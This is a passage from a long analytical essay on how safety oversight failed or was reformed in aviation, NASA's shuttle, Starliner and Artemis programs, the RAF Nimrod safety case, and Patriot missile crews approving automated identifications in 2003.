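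Some airlines have done much better, with unstable approaches on fewer than 1% of flights. They typically require the aircraft to be stable by 1,500 feet, which leaves more time to correct the speed. They also talk to pilots afterwards about what went wrong. Continental Airlines ran an audit in 1996, changed its training in response and repeated the audit in 2000. Klinect and colleagues quote its manager of human factors training, who reported better use of checklists and a 70% fall in approaches that did not meet the criteria. He was describing his own airline's program, and other things may have changed in those four years, but the airline did measure practice again after changing the training.

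At Bedford, recorder analysis would have been a better choice than an observer, who cannot offer anonymity to a company's only two pilots. One search of the memory card would have revealed the habit of skipping the check months before the crash. Someone outside the company would have had to run the search, because the chief pilot was unlikely to report himself.

Even then, finding the habit would not have ended it. The crews in the NBAA's sample flew for operators that already collected this data, yet they skipped the check or left it incomplete on more than one flight in six. Perhaps nobody had looked for that check in the data until the NTSB asked. James Klinect, who runs the organization that conducts these audits, told a 2013 safety conference that airlines often hand the findings to staff who are already overloaded, and that data about accidents that have not happened does not seem urgent.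 He recommended an independent board, mainly of working pilots, to review the findings and take proposals to management.

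## Columbia and NASA's independent technical authority

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke apart over Texas while returning from orbit, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit its left wing during the launch 16 days earlier. The investigators blamed NASA's organization as much as the foam. The managers who had to keep to the launch schedule also decided which technical requirements a flight did not have to meet, a conflict similar to that of the chief pilot at Bedford, who was responsible for enforcing a rule that he was breaking himself. The investigators recommended giving control of technical requirements to an authority with no responsibility for schedule or cost.

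### From design violation to repair job

Foam insulated the shuttle's external fuel tank. The design specifications did not allow foam to strike the orbiter, the winged craft that carried the crew, but pieces came off the tank, perhaps on every mission, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). One source was the bipod ramp, a wedge of foam near the struts that held the orbiter's nose to the tank. The left-hand ramp had lost foam on about 10% of the flights for which there was visible evidence.

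NASA responded to the foam much as it had to the eroded O-rings. After the first strikes, engineers concluded that the orbiter could tolerate the damage, and each safe return extended the range of damage that counted as normal. The foam caused even less concern than the O-rings had. NASA had always expected to repair the orbiter's heat-resistant tiles between flights and had budgeted for it, so foam damage looked like more routine maintenance. The Board found no memos expressing growing concern like those Thiokol's engineers had written.

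A reform made after Challenger may have contributed to the Columbia accident. NASA had started to label anomalies "in-family" if they fell within past experience and "out-of-family" if they did not, to direct attention to the most serious problems. Foam strikes got less attention because they were in-family, but the familiarity of a problem is a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

In October 2002 a large piece of foam from the bipod ramp came off during the launch of mission STS-112 and damaged part of a booster. NASA had classed every earlier known loss from the ramp as an in-flight anomaly. This time managers gave it the lower status of an "action" and set a deadline for a fix that fell after the next launch. They later postponed the deadline until after Columbia's flight. The review for the next launch mostly restated earlier assessments of foam loss. After foam struck Columbia, Linda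 Ham, who chaired the team managing its mission, asked to see that review's reasoning and called it "lousy" in an email.

The foam hit Columbia 81.9 seconds after launch. Engineers at several NASA centres began to study the strike without waiting for instructions, but the foam was about 400 times larger than the objects that their damage-prediction software, Crater, could model. The Boeing engineers who ran Crater in Houston were using it for the first time without guidance from the company's more experienced team in California.

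Pictures of the wing would have helped engineers assess the damage. Engineers at the Kennedy Space Center asked the Defense Department for some, but program managers cancelled the request and apologized to the department because the engineers had not used "proper channels". The Debris Assessment Team, which was analysing the strike, made its own request through the engineering directorate at the Johnson Space Center. Managers asked the team to demonstrate a "mandatory need" but did not explain how to do so. The team needed pictures to show that the damage was dangerous, but had to show that it was dangerous to get the pictures. Thiokol's engineers had faced the same reversed burden of proof the night before Challenger's launch.

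The team's analysis was then shortened for more senior managers, from a 40-minute briefing to a three-minute item at Ham's meeting. The title of one slide suggested that the test data erred on the safe side, and only the slide's last lines showed how far the strike was outside the range of those tests.

NASA's regulations required Ham's team to meet every day during a mission, but over the years the program had decided that this was unnecessary. Managers were therefore neglecting one of their own procedures while insisting that engineers go through the proper channels.

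The Board later fired foam at a wing panel of the same type and broke a hole in it. It concluded that if NASA had learned of the damage early in the flight, another shuttle might have been able to rescue the crew, although the attempt would have been difficult.

### Echoes of Challenger

Sally Ride, who served on both inquiries, heard "echoes" of Challenger in the Columbia evidence. The Board devoted a chapter to the comparison and found that NASA had come to accept both anomalies in the same way. Like Vaughan, the Board rejected the idea that NASA knowingly gambled with its crews' lives. The people who approved these flights believed the risk was small. Richard Feynman had compared the launches before Challenger to Russian roulette, but a player of that game knows that the next shot may be fatal.

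Vaughan largely wrote the chapter herself, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, so the Board's agreement with her is not independent confirmation of her theory. The chapter also makes the two histories look more alike than they were by stating that NASA demoted the O-ring joint from Criticality 1 to 1R, when the Rogers Commission had documented the opposite change. But the main evidence about Columbia does not depend on her theory. Managers gave the October strike a lower classification than earlier ones and postponed the fix twice.

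### Why the reforms of 1986 did not hold

The Rogers Commission recommended a safety office at headquarters with direct authority over safety throughout NASA. The agency created the office in July 1986 but did not give it that authority. The space flight centres kept their own safety organizations, which got most of their money from the programs they were supposed to oversee. In 1990 GAO warned that these organizations were not fully independent and proposed funding them centrally, but NASA never did so.

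The shuttle's budget then lost 40% of its purchasing power in a decade. In 1996 NASA began to transfer much of the work, including safety oversight, to a single contractor. NASA cut its own mandatory inspections by more than half, and many experienced engineers changed jobs. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that by 2003 the shuttle program was deciding how much safety support to "buy" from each centre. One official at Johnson represented the centre, the program and headquarters at different points in the safety process, and also ran a pre-launch review that assessed his own activities.

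The Board's explanation is that NASA had undone some of the changes made after Challenger and had never made the most important one, which was to make the safety office independent of the program. The office could advise and object, but the program kept control of requirements and money. Columbia is therefore evidence against a safety office that depends on the program, but weaker evidence about whether a truly independent one would have worked.

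A long run of safe flights made the cuts easier to defend. In 2001 a senior NASA official testified that the agency had reduced the shuttle's risk "by more than a factor of five". By the calculation used earlier, the 87 safe missions between Challenger and Columbia's last flight could rule out only loss rates above about 3.4%, or one flight in 30. NASA may have had other reasons for its estimate, but the flight record could not confirm it.

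NASA listed 4,222 shuttle components as most critical, meaning that their failure could destroy the orbiter and kill the crew. Waivers covered 3,233 of them, about 77%, and more than a third of these waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. Every responsible party had to sign before a launch. The Board thought this consensus process in effect left no one accountable. Each manager could rely on the others' signatures, much as two nurses can rely on each other's check.

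### What the Board recommended

The Board considered whether NASA should revise its policies and procedures, ground the shuttle for good, or change who controlled its technology. The Board doubted that revised procedures would be enough and wanted human space flight to continue, so it chose the third option.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board asked NASA to create an independent technical engineering authority. The authority would own the technical standards for every part of the shuttle, and only it could waive them. It would analyse hazards across the whole vehicle, look for trends, decide what counted as an anomaly, and independently verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or program cost. In a separate recommendation, the Board asked that the headquarters safety office have direct control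 over the shuttle's safety staff and its own budget. Warwick, writing for FlightGlobal, quoted Board member Stephen Turcotte on the reason: "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

The power to decide what counts as an anomaly matters alongside the power over waivers because it determines which problems must be examined. Managers did not need a waiver to avoid a full investigation of the STS-112 strike because they could give it a lower status.

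The Board had looked for organizations that already separated these powers. In the US Navy's nuclear propulsion program and its submarine safety program, SUBSAFE, the people who control the technical requirements do not manage the schedule. The director of the nuclear program serves for at least eight years. Staff record the reasons for every technical requirement, so a later engineer who wants to relax one can find out why it exists. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit company, independently checks Air Force rockets before launch.

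The Navy had run its reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident, and Air Force launches failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. But the Board picked these organizations because they were known for safety, and it did not look for similarly structured organizations with bad records. The Navy also trained its staff intensively, including more than 5,000 people who had studied Challenger, and Air Force and commercial launches may have differed in many ways besides who checked them. The comparison is good evidence that separate authority can work alongside those other strengths, but it doesn't establish how much separate authority would achieve alone.

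### One waiver under two systems

Here is an invented example of how the recommendation would change a decision. A contractor finds that a batch of tank foam sticks less firmly than the specification requires, and replacing it would delay a launch by two months.

Under the old system, the contractor writes a case for flying, arguing that earlier tanks with weak foam came to no harm. The tank office endorses the case and takes it to a meeting run by the program manager, who controls the specification, the budget and the launch date. A safety engineer attends, but the program pays for the engineer's work and the contractor has nearly all the data. If the engineer can't show that the foam is dangerous, the manager grants a waiver, which may then go ten years without a review.

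Under the Board's proposal, the manager can request the waiver but cannot grant it. The authority's own engineers decide whether the weak foam is an anomaly, compare it with the trend on earlier flights and work out what a loose piece could hit. They may refuse the waiver or approve it for one flight on condition that someone photographs the wing in orbit. If they refuse, the manager has to replace the foam or bring better evidence. The two-month delay matters a great deal to the manager but is not a reason for the authority to approve the waiver.

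The authority's independence protects the decision from production pressure, but the standard could still loosen. An honest authority could raise the accepted amount of foam loss one review at a time, as the paper mill's engineer did with the pump's vibration. The Board's proposal partly guards against this by requiring the authority to analyse trends, which should at some point lead it to compare the latest flight with the original specification. Its engineers would still need the time and inclination to make that comparison.

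### What NASA built

NASA opened its Engineering and Safety Center in 2003 at the Langley Research Center in Virginia. The center runs independent tests and analyses and is not funded by the programs it examines. This addressed one of the Board's complaints, that safety staff had to argue with people who had more information and better tools. But the center only gives advice and has no power over waivers.

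NASA set up the first version of the technical authority in 2004 and 2005. The agency's chief engineer held the authority and issued warrants to senior engineers, each of whom became responsible for the standards in one system or discipline. Michael Griffin became NASA's administrator in April 2005, and within about a year he had replaced the warrants with an arrangement whose basic structure NASA still uses.

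That arrangement has three technical authorities, for engineering, for safety and mission assurance, and for health and medicine. Each has a chain of command from headquarters down through the centres, separate from the one that runs the programs. A program manager still runs the program and accepts its risks, but needs the relevant authority's approval to depart from a standard it owns. If a decision puts people at risk, the authority must agree that the risk is acceptable, and the people exposed to it must consent.

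The system that replaced the warrant system is less separate than the body the Board described. It relies on engineers at the centres, who know the hardware but whose centres also have an interest in their programs' success. The warrant system made the authority more distinct, but it added a second structure alongside the existing one. Either system could lose its independence, the replacement by being too close to the programs and the warrant system by being too isolated from them.

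NASA also created a formal process for dissent. Someone who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or ask for a higher-level review. If they ask for a review, the two sides set out the facts and their positions, and the dispute goes up through the management and technical lines, to the administrator if necessary. This process would have given the Debris Assessment Team a recognized way to challenge the refusal of its request for pictures, though an engineer still has to be willing to use it against a superior.

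In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety openly advised against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might come off a different set of ramps on the tank. Griffin decided to launch. The two officials did not appeal, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the orbiter. Discovery returned safely in July. Unlike the doubts of Thiokol's engineers, these objections reached the person who made the final decision. But Griffin was also responsible for NASA's schedule, so his decision was not independent in the Board's sense.

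### A simulated authority

In *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (2005), Dulac, Leveson and colleagues at MIT presented a model of NASA's safety culture and used it to try to predict how the new authority's first design might fail.

The group used system dynamics, which represents an organization as a set of quantities that affect one another, often after a delay. The model's quantities included the launch rate, safety resources, staff skill, the authority's influence and the level of risk. Many of the links between them form loops. An authority with influence attracts capable engineers, whose good analyses give it more influence, and the same loop can run in reverse. In another loop, a period without accidents makes managers more confident, and they move resources from safety to other work. The group ran the model repeatedly with different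 assumptions about quantities that nobody could measure precisely.

In most runs, the authority kept its influence and held down risk for a long time, but it slowly weakened as success made safety look like a solved problem. In the other runs, the authority gained influence quickly and then lost it. Risk rose and serious incidents followed, which persuaded managers to spend more on safety. By then the authority had too little credibility to use the extra resources well. Its staff had more problems than they could handle and approved more and more waivers so that the shuttle could keep flying.

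The two kinds of run therefore differed largely in whether the authority's credibility and capacity held up before the incidents began. In the model, waivers accumulated only after risk had started to climb, so anyone monitoring such a body by counting them would be warned late. A growing backlog of incidents awaiting investigation gave an earlier warning.

The results depend on equations that the group chose, and nobody can measure credibility reliably. NASA also soon abandoned the design, so the predictions were never properly tested. The model is more useful for explaining how an authority could keep all its formal powers and still end up approving whatever it received.

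### Starliner

In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule carried its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the space station. NASA acknowledges that the capsule had problems on its earlier uncrewed missions. On the crewed flight, several thrusters failed as it approached the station. NASA sent the capsule back empty in September, and the astronauts, who had expected to stay little more than a week, returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

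In February 2026 NASA classed the Starliner flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, which also covers the two shuttle losses. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026) reports that the inquiry blamed the agency's leadership and culture as well as the hardware. Berger's *NASA chief classifies Starliner flight as "Type A" mishap* (2026) reports that Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, acknowledged failings at both Boeing and NASA in a letter to staff.

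NASA's technical authorities and formal route for dissent had existed for well over a decade by then, but they did not prevent these failings. The classification also came about 20 months after the launch. A mishap class is different from an in-flight anomaly, but the delay, like the STS-112 strike, raises the concern that an organization may be slow to formally classify its own problems.

Starliner may also have exposed a limit of the Board's remedy. NASA buys rides on the capsule, which Boeing designed and owns. An engineer can be fully independent of NASA's program managers and still depend on Boeing for much of the information. The Board had described a similar dependence after the 1996 shuttle contract.

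NASA's 2024 decision to bring Starliner home empty is some evidence that independent technical authority works. The decision embarrassed Boeing and lengthened the astronauts' mission by months, but NASA was not confident enough in the thrusters to put the crew back on board. Doubt about the capsule was enough to rule out a crewed return, whereas engineers in 2003 had to prove that the orbiter was unsafe. It is hard to say whether the technical authorities deserve the credit, since everyone involved also remembered Columbia.

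### Artemis II

The first Orion capsule to fly around the Moon, on the uncrewed Artemis I mission, returned in December 2022 with unexpected damage to its heat shield. The shield's material, Avcoat, should char and wear away gradually, but pieces of the charred layer had broken off. The public learned how serious the damage was about a year and a half later, when NASA's inspector general published close-up photographs.

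NASA attributed the damage to gas trapped inside the shield. Artemis I had used a "skip" re-entry, in which the capsule dips into the atmosphere, rises and then descends again. During the skip the surface cooled, but heat already in the material kept producing gas. Where the gas could not escape, it cracked the outer layer. The Space Review reports that officials recognized the importance of permeability only when they examined parts of the shield that had not cracked.

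The shield for the crewed Artemis II mission was even less permeable, according to Fortune (2026), and replacing it would have delayed the flight by more than a year. In December 2024 NASA decided to keep the shield and shorten the skip, so that the surface would stay hot and not trap gas beneath it.

NASA argued that it understood the problem and had removed the conditions that caused it. Engineers had reproduced the damage on the ground by blasting samples with very hot gas. In National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test*, Howard Hu, who managed the Orion program, predicted that some char loss might still occur, but less than on Artemis I. Jud Ready, an outside materials expert at the Georgia Institute of Technology, called NASA's work "a rigorous study" in Scientific American's *Heat shield worries resurface as the Artemis II moon mission nears reentry*. NASA had done much more about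 the heat shield than it did about the foam, which it never tested against a wing panel before Columbia flew.

The best-known critic was Charles Camarda, a heat-shield researcher and former astronaut who flew on the first shuttle mission after Columbia. He objected to using the same heat shield without first testing the new trajectory on an uncrewed flight, Scientific American reports. Re-entry heats all 186 blocks of the shield and the seams between them at once, while a ground test heats a sample. He called the decision "playing Russian roulette", according to Live Science's *Artemis II heat shield aced its blistering reentry, ghostly underwater photo reveals*. The Board's objection to Feynman's use of that comparison applies here too, because NASA's managers believed they had dealt with the danger.

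Camarda's complaint about the process is harder to dismiss. In *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns*, he describes a meeting at headquarters on 8 January 2026 that he had expected to be a technical discussion. By his account, Isaacman opened it by declaring the decision final, and Camarda was not allowed to present his case. NASA had also asked an independent team to review its investigation, but the public version of that team's report was heavily redacted, so outsiders could not judge the reasoning. This is only Camarda's account of the meeting, and an agency has to stop debating at some point before a launch. But a meeting held after the decision could inform the critics but not test the decision.

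Artemis II flew in April 2026, and its four astronauts returned safely. By October NASA had counted nine spots of char loss on the main face of its heat shield, compared with 103 on Artemis I, and was still analysing samples of the material.

The count supports NASA's engineering more strongly than the safe landing does. NASA had concluded that gas trapped during the skip caused the damage, changed the re-entry for that reason and correctly predicted a reduction. If that explanation were wrong, there would have been little reason to expect so large a fall, although two shields on two flights could differ for other reasons.

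The safe landing is very weak evidence of how much risk the crew took. By the calculation used for the shuttle, one safe flight can rule out only a loss rate above 95%. The crew would most likely have come home even if Camarda was right that the danger was unacceptable, and NASA could have lost the capsule through bad luck even if it was right to fly. Whether NASA should have tested the trajectory without a crew depends on what engineers knew in January 2026 and on how important it was to avoid a delay of a year or more.

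NASA's response to the Artemis heat shield damage somewhat resembles normalization of deviance. The damage on Artemis I was unexpected, and before Artemis II the program manager was already saying that the crew might see a smaller amount. But NASA reduced the char loss by changing the flight, whereas it had accepted the O-ring damage even as it grew. Later reviewers could treat the nine remaining spots as a defect that still needs fixing or as a safe amount of damage.

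## Nimrod XV230: a safety review that became paperwork

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over southern Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Eighteen months earlier, the Ministry of Defence had completed a review of the hazards that could destroy a Nimrod. The review listed the hazard that probably caused the fire, but the ministry's staff had rated it as tolerable. Three organizations had signed off the review, but nobody had properly assessed this hazard, whereas NASA's engineers had studied the O-rings and the foam at length.

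The defence secretary asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate the wider causes. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), criticizes the ministry and two companies.

### Fuel beside a hot duct

*Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013), a speech to the oil and gas industry, describes the aircraft's last minutes. Two warnings came on within 90 seconds of the aircraft finishing refuelling from a tanker. The crew sent a mayday and turned towards Kandahar, but they could not reach the fire, which was in a part of the lower fuselage with no automatic extinguishers. The Nimrod exploded at about 3,000 feet, six minutes after the first warning.

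Enemy forces near the crash site cut the investigation short, and most of the wreckage later disappeared, so the RAF's Board of Inquiry had to rely largely on photographs and recovered recordings. It concluded that fuel had probably collected in a compartment beside a tank and touched a duct carrying hot air. British and American accident investigators confirmed the Board's main conclusions. Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the duct ignited the fuel. He was less certain where the fuel came from, but thought an overflow during refuelling was the most likely source and a leaking pipe coupling the next most likely.

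The danger had built up in three stages. The original manufacturer fitted the duct in about 1969, its successor added a cooling system to it in about 1979, and permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment followed in about 1989. Nimrods also leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s without causing alarm. Haddon-Cave calls this normalization of deviance. People seem to have got used to the leaks, even though fuel could have reached a duct that was at about 400 degrees.

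### Three organizations and one hazard list

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases became compulsory for Britain's offshore oil industry after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people, and some AI developers now write them too. Older safety rules prescribed specific precautions, whereas a safety case requires the operator to identify the risks and argue that they are under control. Britain created the Military Aviation Authority after the Nimrod crash. The regulator's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* quotes Lord Cullen, who led the Piper Alpha inquiry, as writing that through a safety case the operator "demonstrates to itself the safety of its activities".

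The RAF operated the Nimrod but had little part in writing its safety case. BAE Systems, which had taken over from the companies that designed the aircraft, carried out the first two phases. The ministry's Nimrod project team commissioned this work and did the third phase itself. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the review quoted in the London Review of Books article *Normalisation of Deviance*.

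Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints the review's findings that BAE planned the work badly, rushed it, and left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Many of these had only a vague recommendation for further work. The two groups overlap, and hazard H73, a catastrophic fire at the hot duct, was in both.

At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that its work was complete and ready for them to sign off. Haddon-Cave concluded that BAE deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open. QinetiQ's representative was inadequately briefed, and QinetiQ asked no intelligent questions. The project team signed off the work without having read BAE's reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed it off without having read any of them.

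Vaughan's concept of structural secrecy does not cover deliberate non-disclosure, but the non-disclosure succeeded only because of neglect by the other two parties. Haddon-Cave faults both for not reading the reports, so anyone who read them could presumably have seen the gaps.

The project team then had to deal with the hazards BAE had left open. It had put a relatively junior person in charge of the safety case without adequate supervision. The team rated H73 "Tolerable", which Haddon-Cave thought it plainly was not. The hot duct on another Nimrod, XV227, had ruptured in November 2004, four months before the safety case was finished. He wrote that the rupture should have been a "wake up call".

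George Baber, who led the project team, told the coroner's inquest that the team would not have passed the Nimrod as safe to fly if it had known what it learned later, according to a BBC report reposted in the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*. But the team already knew that a fire at the duct was possible, because H73 was on its list. It still needed a proper assessment of how likely such a fire was and what could prevent it.

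### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave thought the assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" undermined the whole exercise. The aircraft had flown successfully for 30 years, so the people involved believed it was safe and expected the safety case to confirm this. A reviewer who already believes that the aircraft is safe sees an open hazard as unfinished paperwork. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* highlights that the review called the work "archaeological" because BAE's staff collected old design documents instead of analysing the aircraft afresh.

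Thirty years of flying was evidence of safety, but it was weaker than it seemed. The permanent refuelling equipment was only about half that old, so earlier flights could not have shown whether its overflow would reach the duct. The aircraft were also ageing, and the RAF was using them more heavily in Iraq and Afghanistan. The ministry wanted a safety case to find hazards that had not yet caused an accident, which a good flight record could not identify.

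Suppose that one aircraft type in ten has a hidden flaw that could destroy it, and that a careful review finds such flaws 80% of the time. (These numbers are invented.) If the review finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls from 10% to about 2%. If a second, equally careful and independent review also finds nothing, it falls below 0.5%. But if both reviewers would have approved the aircraft whatever the evidence, the chance is still 10%. Their signatures may then do harm, because anyone who trusts them will think the aircraft is much safer than it is.

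The project team was also under heavy production pressure. Haddon-Cave's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* describes how the ministry's logistics organization had to cut its output costs by 20% in about five years. Two wars and delays to the Nimrod's replacement added to the team's work. The ministry abolished the post of RAF chief engineer and ended full airworthiness audits. It also removed a tier of senior officers above Baber, who said he felt "abandoned".

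In 1998 a team set up by the RAF's flight safety inspectorate warned that the Nimrod force was trying to do as much as before with far fewer people. A note of a meeting about the team's report dismissed these concerns as "crew-room level, emotive comment". The inspectorate was one of the organizations lost in the reorganization that followed.

These pressures help explain why the project team neglected the safety case, but they explain less about BAE or QinetiQ. They also came too late to explain why the leaks of the 1970s and 1980s caused no alarm. A critic's website, *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, dates the ministry's airworthiness failures to a policy from 1987.

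Practical drift does not describe the safety case itself very well, because safety cases had been required only since September 2002 and there was no long-established good practice to drift from. The case resembles the surgical checklists that some teams may have ticked all at once from the first week. The supervision that should have caught a bad safety case, however, had weakened over the years.

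### An independent adviser in name

Each organization could believe that another had done, or would do, the difficult part. BAE recommended further work that someone else would have to do. The project team had hired the manufacturer, which ought to have known the aircraft best, and had an adviser to check the manufacturer's work. Haddon-Cave wrote that the project team had "outsourced its thinking". QinetiQ could assume that BAE had done the analysis and that the project team had looked at what it was buying. Hollnagel's two rules about relying on somebody else, which can also make a check by two nurses fail, apply to all three organizations.

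QinetiQ was a separate company from BAE, so it looked independent. But its customer was the project team that wanted the safety case finished. If QinetiQ had refused to endorse the work, it would have had to tell the team that a long and expensive project was incomplete. NASA's technical authority, by contrast, can withhold an approval that a program manager needs.

No one had settled what QinetiQ was supposed to check, either. Haddon-Cave criticized the company for never clarifying its role, and the project team for never properly appointing an independent safety adviser to audit the safety case.

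The more basic problem was that QinetiQ had not read the reports, so it knew little about the safety case beyond what BAE chose to present. Its endorsement therefore added almost nothing to BAE's assurance that the work was complete. A different contract might have made it easier for QinetiQ to refuse to endorse the work, but QinetiQ would still have had to read the reports to find a reason.

### How the companies and the ministry replied

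BAE first responded publicly that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined" (quoted in *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*, Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). This is a fair point about the source of the fuel, given how little wreckage investigators had. It weakens Haddon-Cave's claim that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident, which depends on his having identified the right cause. But it does not rebut his criticism of the safety case itself, because a catastrophic fire hazard needed a proper assessment whether or not it later destroyed an aircraft.

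BAE also acknowledged failings in how it had applied its own procedures, accepted full responsibility for them and apologized "unreservedly", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*. That is a narrower admission than saying it had misled its customer. Three weeks after the review came out, Campaign Against Arms Trade's *BAE Chairman dismisses Nimrod Review conclusions* (2009) reported that BAE's chairman had rejected the review's findings. Haddon-Cave accused BAE of having been in denial throughout his inquiry.

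QinetiQ asked for time to study the report. It then appointed Sir Robert Nelson, a former High Court judge, to oversee its own investigation and assess how it ran its advisory work in Britain (*Sir Robert Nelson to head independent review for QinetiQ*, reposted announcement). The defence secretary, Bob Ainsworth, apologized on behalf of the ministry and the RAF on the day of publication (Ministry of Defence, *MOD responds to publication of Nimrod review*, 2009).

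### A regulator and named duty holders

The government accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, 18 of them only in principle, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014). The Authority began work on 1 April 2010 as an independent regulator of air safety across the armed forces.

The second main change was to name "duty holders", people with personal legal responsibility for the risk to life from the aircraft in their charge. FlightGlobal's *UK Military Aviation Authority boss outlines safety* reports that the authority issued its first guidance on duty holders' legal accountability within six weeks of its formation. Haddon-Cave had found it hard to work out who in the ministry was responsible for what, because so many committees dealt with safety.

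A duty holder at the operating level must personally issue a statement that, on the basis of the safety case, every risk to life from the aircraft is at least tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable (Atherton, 2014). Flying stops if there is no statement or the duty holder withdraws it. The burden of proof is therefore on the person who wants to fly, as it should have been the night before Challenger's launch. Legal responsibility also gives the duty holder a strong reason to read the safety case before signing. But the project team rated H73 "tolerable," and a bad analysis could still mislead a conscientious duty holder.

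Haddon-Cave also wanted safety cases to be succinct, accessible, easy to understand and in proportion to the risk, with few documents, and he wanted the ministry to write them itself. He proposed calling them "Risk Cases", presumably so that writers would start by looking for danger instead of trying to prove safety. The government rejected the name.

### What later reviews found

The MAA External Audit Panel examined the authority every few years. In 2012 it commented on the authority's progress against each of Haddon-Cave's recommendations. By 2014 it judged the authority effective and was satisfied that the ministry had implemented the recommendations as intended and that no issues from 2012 remained, according to its *MEAP17 Report* (2017). The 2017 panel had nine members, drawn from bodies including the civil aviation and workplace safety regulators, though it met at the request of the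 authority's own director. The 2014 verdict is good evidence that the new arrangements existed and that the regulator was working, but weaker evidence about the quality of individual safety cases.

The Military Aviation Authority's manual reports that safety cases were "all too often" a store of evidence with nothing to connect it to the claim that the aircraft was safe. Equipment teams often managed them, although operators have to rely on them. The authority's audits also found that people had a poor understanding of how to develop and use a safety case. These findings are close to Haddon-Cave's own complaints, and the regulator has little reason to exaggerate them.

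The authority commissioned outside researchers, who reported in October 2016, and then revised its rules to put the argument first. In its manual, the authority now asks for a clear link from each safety claim through the reasoning to the evidence, and for a separate, concise report that summarizes the case at a given time.

An auditor can easily check whether a safety case contains such an argument, but it is harder to check whether duty holders would refuse to sign a weak safety case. If they rarely refuse, the safety cases could be good, or the duty holders could be signing whatever they receive.

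## Patriot missile crews in 2003: approving an automated identification

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews operating Patriot, a ground-based air and missile defense system, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. In each case, the software had wrongly classified a radar track as a missile, and the soldiers overseeing it did not catch the mistake. The crew that fired at the Tornado complied with its rules of engagement and had about a minute at most to check the classification, whereas the organizations that signed off the Nimrod safety case had time to read it and did not.

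### What the software decided and what the crew decided

A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control van in which two people run the engagement. The radar follows each object in the air as a "track", which the software classifies mainly by how the object flies. The battery can also challenge an aircraft electronically, as the F-15 pilots did in 1994. A correct reply identifies the aircraft as friendly, but an aircraft that doesn't reply may be an enemy or a friend with broken equipment.

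John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes the crew's remaining role in *Patriot Wars* (2017). The crew should add information that the software lacks, decide whether the track is really hostile and apply the rules of engagement. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorizes it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Operators can also abort a missile in flight.

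If nobody is paying attention, the system holds fire in semi-automatic mode and shoots in automatic mode. But if an operator authorizes whatever the software recommends, semi-automatic mode gives the same result as automatic mode, only a little later. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated.

### The Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the RAF Board of Inquiry's findings. At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, the Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq when a Patriot crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming directly towards them. They challenged the track, got no reply and fired in self-defence.

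The Board said the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives the time as less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments, but neither source explains the difference.

If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But they thought a missile was heading for them, so waiting must have looked dangerous, and the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats but did not focus on recognizing false alarms.

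The crew also had few ways to check the identification on their screen. Their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The crew's battery had not loaded the codes for one of the two identification modes in use. The other mode was working, but the Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit.

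The crew probably took the missing reply as confirmation of what was on the screen. But the lack of a reply was already one of the software's criteria for classifying a track as hostile, so the crew learned almost nothing new from it. The Board also criticized the classification criteria, which covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world and not just the weapons Iraq was known to have.

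### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. According to Hawley, they had batteries put their launchers on standby and leave the system in automatic mode. The system could still select a target but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. According to the official summary reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told its command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery also identified a missile and decided that the missile was aimed at the battery and the unit it was defending. The three stations became "increasingly confident" because they agreed, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

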